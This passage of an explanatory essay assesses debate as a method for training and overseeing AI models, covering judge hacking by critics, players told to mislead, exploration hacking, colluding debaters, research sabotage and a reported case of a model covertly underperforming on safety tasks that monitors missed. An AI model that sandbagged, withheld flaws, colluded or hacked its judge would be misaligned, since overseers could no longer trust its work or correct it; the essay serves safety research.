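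In a further test, the researchers froze the solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So the critic can learn to recognise more errors than it can get the judge to accept. The judge may change its initial view too rarely, or its votes may be too noisy for the critic to learn from. Either problem would help explain why accuracy levelled off lower under debate than under training with the true answers.

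Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than plain RLAIF. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the model learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner, perhaps because the model had to put effort into the format instead of the mathematics.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

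To simulate a wider gap between judge and model, Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's private reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to rely on what it read. Its verdicts got worse fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply to the critique. Accuracy on new problems followed the same order.

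With a rebuttal added, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, because a single critique was already enough to keep it reliable. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals did not measurably improve single verdicts, but left open whether they might matter in training. In this experiment, rebuttals helped in training when the judge was too weak to check much for itself.

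The critic invented flaws in the proposer's work, and the proposer responded with emphatic language and accusations of its own. Yet after reading both speeches, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did after reading the critique alone. The two players' persuasive tactics may have cancelled each other out, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Players instructed to mislead

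In other runs, the players had instructions to be dishonest. The proposer was supposed to give a wrong final answer, and the critic was supposed to persuade the judge to reach the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. Proposers with these instructions began with much lower accuracy, and some revealed the instruction in their solutions. Training then raised their accuracy to about the same peak as that of proposers with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think the model learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win the judge's approval than defending a false answer.

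Proposers also recovered under RLAIF, so the recovery can't be credited to debate alone. It came from rewarding the model for convincing a fairly competent judge, and the critic then kept the judge reliable. With the weakened judge, critics instructed to be dishonest kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge believed them. Even so, the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did against a critic with ordinary instructions.

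The reward overrode the instruction to lie when lying lost debates, and the critic's instruction to be honest when honesty lost them. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild stress test, since a model that became dishonest through training might not drop the habit as readily as it drops an instruction.

### The limit on the critic's length

All of these results depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer speeches and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour the longer text. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The proposer was losing almost regardless of what it wrote, so its rewards gave it little to learn from.

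The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to the solution it has read, while the proposer has to write a solution that can withstand any attack. This is partly intended, since a solution that survives a determined attack is more likely to be right. But with this judge, the advantage was so large that learning stopped.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the takeover. The runs behaved similarly, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Accuracy did not fall. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, which is the kind a weak judge most needs help with. In the drug-trial and bridge examples, a critic would need more than 150 words to show why a particular step fails.

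Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise describes debate as promising for training but preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge. A word limit is a crude restraint. The researchers had to find it by trial and error, and they could tell that it worked because they had the answers to the problems.

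### Why one judge held up and the other did not

Both 2026 training studies used a proposer, a critic and a frozen judge on mathematics problems. The judge got steadily worse in one study but stayed reliable for much longer in the other.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH | Problems similar to a hard school contest |
| Room to improve | Little, since the starting model could solve most of them | Considerable, since the starting model solved fewer than two-thirds |
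| Model in training | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No such limit |
| Length of a critique | At most 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Runs | One of each method | Three of RLAIF, four of debate, one with true answers |

Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems matters most. If the starting model can already solve nearly all of them and judge solutions well, it has little real skill left to learn, so the easiest way to gain more reward is to influence the judge. On this view, part of the accuracy gain in Wells and colleagues' study might come from the model learning to reason within the 768-token cap.

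Critique length probably matters at least as much. Wells and colleagues let critics write about four times as much as the longest critiques in Kenton and colleagues' study. When Kenton and colleagues removed the length limit, their critic also learned to hack the judge, even on problems with plenty of room for improvement, so hard problems are not enough to prevent this. The gap between judge and debater may have contributed too. Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than the Qwen model, whereas Flash Lite started out slightly better at the problems than the model trained against it. Wells and colleagues' stronger judge did take longer to hack.

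Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the order of importance is a guess. Running the DeepMind set-up on easier problems with the same word limit would help separate the effects of the first two.

### How far the results reach

The gain in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats every answer as independent. The model answers each problem several times, and if it gets a problem wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. If the answers contain only a quarter as much information as the same number of independent answers would, the probability falls to about 93%.

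The 45% figure is even less certain, because the accuracy with true answers comes from a single run. The 95% interval for that accuracy alone would put debate's share of the gap anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

Debate also trained at a quarter of RLAIF's learning rate, because training two players was less stable at higher rates, and only half of each batch went to writing solutions. Slower learning could delay judge hacking by itself, so it may explain some of the judge's steadiness that would otherwise be credited to the critic. It is harder to see how slower learning would produce a higher peak. A long RLAIF run at the lower rate would show how much of the difference remains.

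Any method of this kind is easier to apply in mathematics, because a solution is right or wrong and a judge can often check a disputed step. But when only the final answer is scored, the judge still has to decide whether the answer happens to be right even if the critic finds a real flaw in the reasoning. To do so, the judge may have to solve the problem from scratch, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

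These games are also much simpler than those the theorists have designed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate, using a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the QuALITY story questions. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the honest strategies that exist in theory. They think model size alone doesn't explain the problem. But even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so it's hard to tell whether the protocol is flawed or the model was just too weak to follow the rules.

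Developers would most want a judge for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research or weighing one value against another. Kenton and colleagues suggest studying these tasks by training small models with a small judge, then having a much stronger model that took no part in the training grade the results. This would reveal judge hacking only if the same arguments didn't also mislead the stronger model, and models from different companies already make many of the same errors.

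## Does honest debate show that a model is aligned?

Suppose a developer solves the problems in the training studies, and the judge reaches the right verdict in almost every debate. That would not yet make the model safe to use, because three different claims are involved:

- The judge's verdict on a debate is right.
- The trained model answers honestly when nobody is arguing against it.
- People can trust the model in deployment, where it takes actions as well as answering questions.

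A judge can reach the right verdict by catching a model in a lie, so correct verdicts don't show that the model is honest. A model can also answer every question truthfully and still, during a long experiment, do something harmful that nobody thinks to ask about. Experiments so far have tested whether judges reach the right verdict and, mostly on maths problems, whether models are honest. None has tested how a debate-trained model behaves in real work.

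### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In UK AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving tried to connect the judge's verdicts in a debate to trust in the deployed model. They wrote out the argument a developer would have to make and marked where evidence was missing.

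They imagine a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question that would take a person one or two weeks, works on it for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The researchers then reset the data centre. They focus most on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

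The argument has four links:

1. Debate training has taught the model to play close to its best.
2. A model that plays close to its best gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in deployment, because training continues.
4. The setting can absorb the errors that remain.

All four links in the argument have to hold. A developer who was 80% sure of each link, given the earlier ones, would be only 41% sure of the whole argument. Buhl and her co-authors themselves say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

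They define honesty as giving correct answers, which differs from the everyday meaning. An agent could write a paper made up of true statements chosen to mislead, and the paper could pass a debate about whether it contains anything false. Debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper reduces this risk somewhat, but they think other methods may be necessary.

### Does the game reward the truth?

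Nobody can check the model's hardest answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that would take far too long to run. This procedure would follow every possible argument and counterargument to its end and have a simulated human judge rule on each one. The developer has to show that a real debate, which follows only one line of argument, gives nearly the same answers, and that the imaginary procedure is nearly always right.

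The main threat to the first of these is obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which handles this problem when arguments are stable and returns no answer when they aren't.

The imaginary procedure might also be wrong. Researchers know some things from long experience that they can't defend step by step, such as which project looks promising. A debater can also use one word in two senses. Suppose Alice argues that a new model is safe, using "safe" in one subclaim to mean that it passed the company's tests and in another to mean that it will not harm anyone. The judge sees only one subclaim, so can't notice the switch. Protocols with cross-examination penalize this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. UK AISI hopes that a future protocol can combine the two approaches.

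Commenters on the forum version of the sketch raised their strongest concerns about the human judge. One worried that debates would lead people to questions nobody had considered, which they would answer confusedly or only after long philosophical reflection. The UK AISI team broadly agreed and proposed looking for protocols that report uncertainty when questions are too different from those people handle well. People can know the limits of their understanding without knowing what lies beyond them, as physicists knew where Newton's theory was failing long before they had relativity to replace it. The drawback is that the model may know useful things that nobody can safely ask it for. The team conceded that the plan fails if success in a contest between AIs depends on those answers.

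### Training that stops short

A model can stop improving without having found its best strategy. As evidence that training can find the best strategy, the sketch cites games simple enough to list every situation in a table, where a computer can quickly work out the best play. Debate is not such a game, and the sketch calls this evidence weak. Guan and Hou's players, for example, did not find the honest strategies. One forum commenter expected the opposite problem, that debaters would keep improving however long they train. A developer would then need some sign other than a plateau to tell when they are good enough.

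A model might also miss the best strategy on purpose, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that the model never tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for when an agent strategically alters what it explores during training to influence the outcome. This often means giving up reward, whereas reward hacking means getting a high score in an unintended way and doesn't require the model to act strategically. Exploration hacking can also be a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, when the test itself involves training.

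Suppose Bob sees a flaw in Alice's research plan, but pointing it out would teach the researchers something he would rather they didn't know. If he mentions it in even one debate in a hundred, the judge rewards him and training makes him do it more often, but if he never mentions it, there is nothing to reward, however many debates he has. He then behaves just as he would if he couldn't see the flaw. Jang and colleagues conclude that this kind of withholding, called exploration hacking, is a possible failure of training in sufficiently capable models, though simple forms appear to be detectable.

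The sketch therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about this approach, Pfau treats showing that training has converged as essentially the same task as preventing exploration hacking. The sketch suggests several ways to get this evidence. A developer could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was not holding back. The developer could also have a trusted model write many drafts and keep the best, which gives a minimum for what further exploration should achieve. The authors prefer these measurements to searching for scheming because reward is much easier to define than intentions. They also expect to need new techniques for examining a model's internals, and call the lack of an exploration guarantee a major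 gap.

One commenter thought this left most of the alignment problem to be solved in obtaining the guarantee. Suppose the model knows a random 20-character password that people can check but not guess. With letters and digits there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, so training would never find the right one by chance. A guarantee that covered every case would have to ensure that the model reveals the password anyway. The commenter considered making a model give people any knowledge they can verify almost as hard as alignment itself, but thought ordinary methods could handle some cases at some levels of capability. The sketch assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman, so it may not need the guarantee in its strongest form, but nobody has said exactly how strong the guarantee must be.

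An experiment by Ryd and colleagues, reported in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, gives some reason for hope. They used weaker supervisors to try to restore the abilities of models that deliberately underperformed. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed. Training the models first on the weak supervisor's own answers, and then with reinforcement learning, recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance. The first stage apparently got the models to try correct answers, which the second could then reinforce. But researchers had made these models underperform, and they could measure the recovery on the maths, science and programming problems they used. Debate training would have to detect an unknown habit on questions without an answer key.

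### When the debaters share an aim

Two dishonest debaters who each want to win can help a judge almost as much as an honest debater facing a liar, the case that advocates of debate usually describe. Similarly, two rival car dealers will each tell a customer what is wrong with the other's car, but neither will mention a fault that both cars share.

Debate is supposed to prevent two copies of a model from cooperating by making one copy's gain the other's loss. Suppose one copy, Alice, submits a flawed paper, and the other, Bob, reviews it. If Bob says nothing, Alice gets the whole reward, and if he points out the flaw, he takes most of it from her. No agreement between them can raise both scores. But the copies may share other goals. If both care more about getting the paper accepted than about their scores, Bob's silence gets them both what they want.

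Training should break this arrangement because Bob scores higher when he speaks up, but only if he sometimes tries it. The sketch therefore relies on the exploration guarantee again to deal with cooperation. In reply to a commenter, the UK AISI team said that a debater that deliberately stays silent about a flaw misses out on reward, and that a good test of exploration should reveal this. They had only suggested such tests and did not know whether any would work. They also worried that the debaters might cooperate with the model that simulates the human judge, though that model could be much less capable than the debaters and perhaps too weak to scheme.

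Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that models which are already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that are not misaligned enough to do this, and to train them in a way that discourages such cooperation at each step. A developer could then run full debates occasionally in deployment to catch bad behaviour. This plan is plausible for a model whose aims are still forming, but the developer needs some evidence from outside the debate that the starting model is aligned enough. The team's mild stress test, in which they instructed players to mislead, does not provide that evidence.

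*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a model may have hidden, undesirable aims even if it debates honestly and the debates end in correct verdicts.

### From honest answers to safe work

A model might behave well in training but differently in deployment. The sketch addresses this by making the two situations as similar as possible. Debate continues in deployment on every answer and action, with questions such as whether this is the right next step, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the results. The finished paper must also pass several debates by a specially trained "checker" version of the model.

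How much it helps to repeat a debate depends on why debates fail. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate and the chances are independent, it has about a 0.03% chance of passing five. If the same blind spot causes every failure, its chance of passing all five is still 20%.

The last link is that a few errors do little harm. The authors borrow Christiano's notion of a low-stakes setting, in which no small number of decisions can do much damage. They express the total loss, compared with a perfectly behaved system, as

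$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T)$$

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the delay before retraining, *T* is the number of decisions and ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The first term is the loss from adapting to new conditions and the second is the loss from the remaining errors. If the number of decisions quadruples, the first term doubles and the second quadruples.

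The researchers assume that a scheming model would use each error to do as much harm as possible, then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or two on average. If errors are independent, the chance that it makes enough errors in one run is roughly 1 in 20,000 if sabotage takes ten bad actions, and 59% if it takes two. The calculation fails if the agent can save its errors for one run. A hundred runs allow 200 errors on average, and an agent that made them all at once would still have an error rate of 0.1%. The researchers therefore reset the data centre after each run, so the argument depends on the agent not interfering with the reset.

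Commenters doubted that the arrangements would last, since a persuasive model might talk someone into relaxing them. Buhl, replying as marie db, agreed that this was the weakest part of the sketch. She said the authors had spent less time on it because they hoped to move on to high-stakes settings, where a single error can be disastrous and retraining afterwards comes too late. One idea for those settings is to debate several candidate actions before the agent carries any out.

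A case from November 2026 shows how an average can hide poor work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report that the model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed such behaviour, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. Marcus Williams commented that there was no evidence the behaviour was strategic. The model may have judged the tasks dubious and underperformed rather than refuse openly.

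If one task in 20 were safety research, a developer who tracked only the overall completion rate would see 15.7% instead of 16%. Debates about whether a paper is true might also miss the underperformance, because a model can do less than it could without saying anything false. The sketch proposes asking whether a paper is informative, but the judge would need some idea of what the model could have done.

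Kenton and colleagues give a less ambitious reason to expect debate to improve behaviour. A coding model that earns reward by tampering with its tests may learn more generally that the end justifies the means, an effect called emergent misalignment. If debate catches the tampering, the model doesn't learn this. Debate could therefore reduce one source of bad aims, but this wouldn't show that a model has none. According to the introduction to Christiano's 2026 lectures, no available fix for models that cheat to get high scores is reliable yet.

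UK AISI suggests combining the argument from debate with other evidence, such as evidence from a model's internals or from tests that tempt it to misbehave. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining methods depends on their failing for different reasons. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. Their tentative analysis of seven alignment techniques found many shared ways of failing, though also some differences. A model that hides its aims during debate training might also hide them in a behavioural test, so evidence from its internals would probably add more than such a test.

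*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how alignment researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case helps engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but alignment safety cases tend to justify a system once it exists. The criticism only partly fits this sketch, which was written before any such system existed, to find out what research was missing. The sketch also includes training throughout deployment. But it works out only one danger in detail, research sabotage. Similar arguments about malicious code and the agent's escape would still have to be written.

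### Tasks without an answer key

The training evidence comes from maths, but the safety case concerns open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues say that much of the behaviour people care about is "fuzzy", even in programming, where code should not only pass its tests but also be easy to maintain and respect what the user meant. They see debate as a promising source of rewards for such work but have not yet tested it there.

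There is some reason to expect their result to carry over to fuzzy tasks, since a critic that kept the judge reliable in maths might expose similar tricks in an essay or a research plan. But disputes in maths are easier to settle, and with fuzzy tasks a developer would have to choose rules such as the critic's word limit without any answers to test them against. UK AISI similarly argues that researchers can measure human judges' errors in maths, but elsewhere can only look for verdicts that seem unreasonable or fit a known bias.

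One way round this is to plant a fault in open-ended work, so that the experimenter knows the right verdict even though the task has no answer key. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, did this with Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark built from nine existing pieces of AI safety research. The judge sees either a real project's code or a subtly sabotaged version and has to tell which it is. People do this poorly. Yudelson and colleagues found that debate gave a language model judge little to no benefit over judging alone.

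Another method used many agents in parallel, each looking into one narrowly defined problem that the project might have. Its AUROC was about 0.09 higher than the lone judge's, but the difference was within the noise, so even this gain may not be real. AUROC is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

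The note dates from 17 November 2026, and the work is still under way. Noise large enough to hide a gain of 0.09 could also hide a modest gain from debate. The debaters may also have had little to add because they were no better than the judge at spotting sabotage. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when the critics were better than the judge at telling good work from bad. The result is still discouraging for the safety case, because its most important intended use for debate is finding sabotaged research.

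Planted faults can't represent every kind of question. One forum commenter argued that the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy the next AI system or adopt a new form of governance, depend on how the whole world will respond, and that no debate could come close to proving the answer. A debate could still produce a probability, as prover-estimator debate does, but the human verdict would then be a prediction, and people might learn too late that it was wrong. The sketch also leaves out questions of value. Another participant in the discussion distinguished questions whose answers just take a lot of work to find from questions, including many in ethics, where people have to deliberate about what they want. Deciding whether to deploy a new system involves both, because it requires forecasting what the system will do and deciding how much risk to accept.
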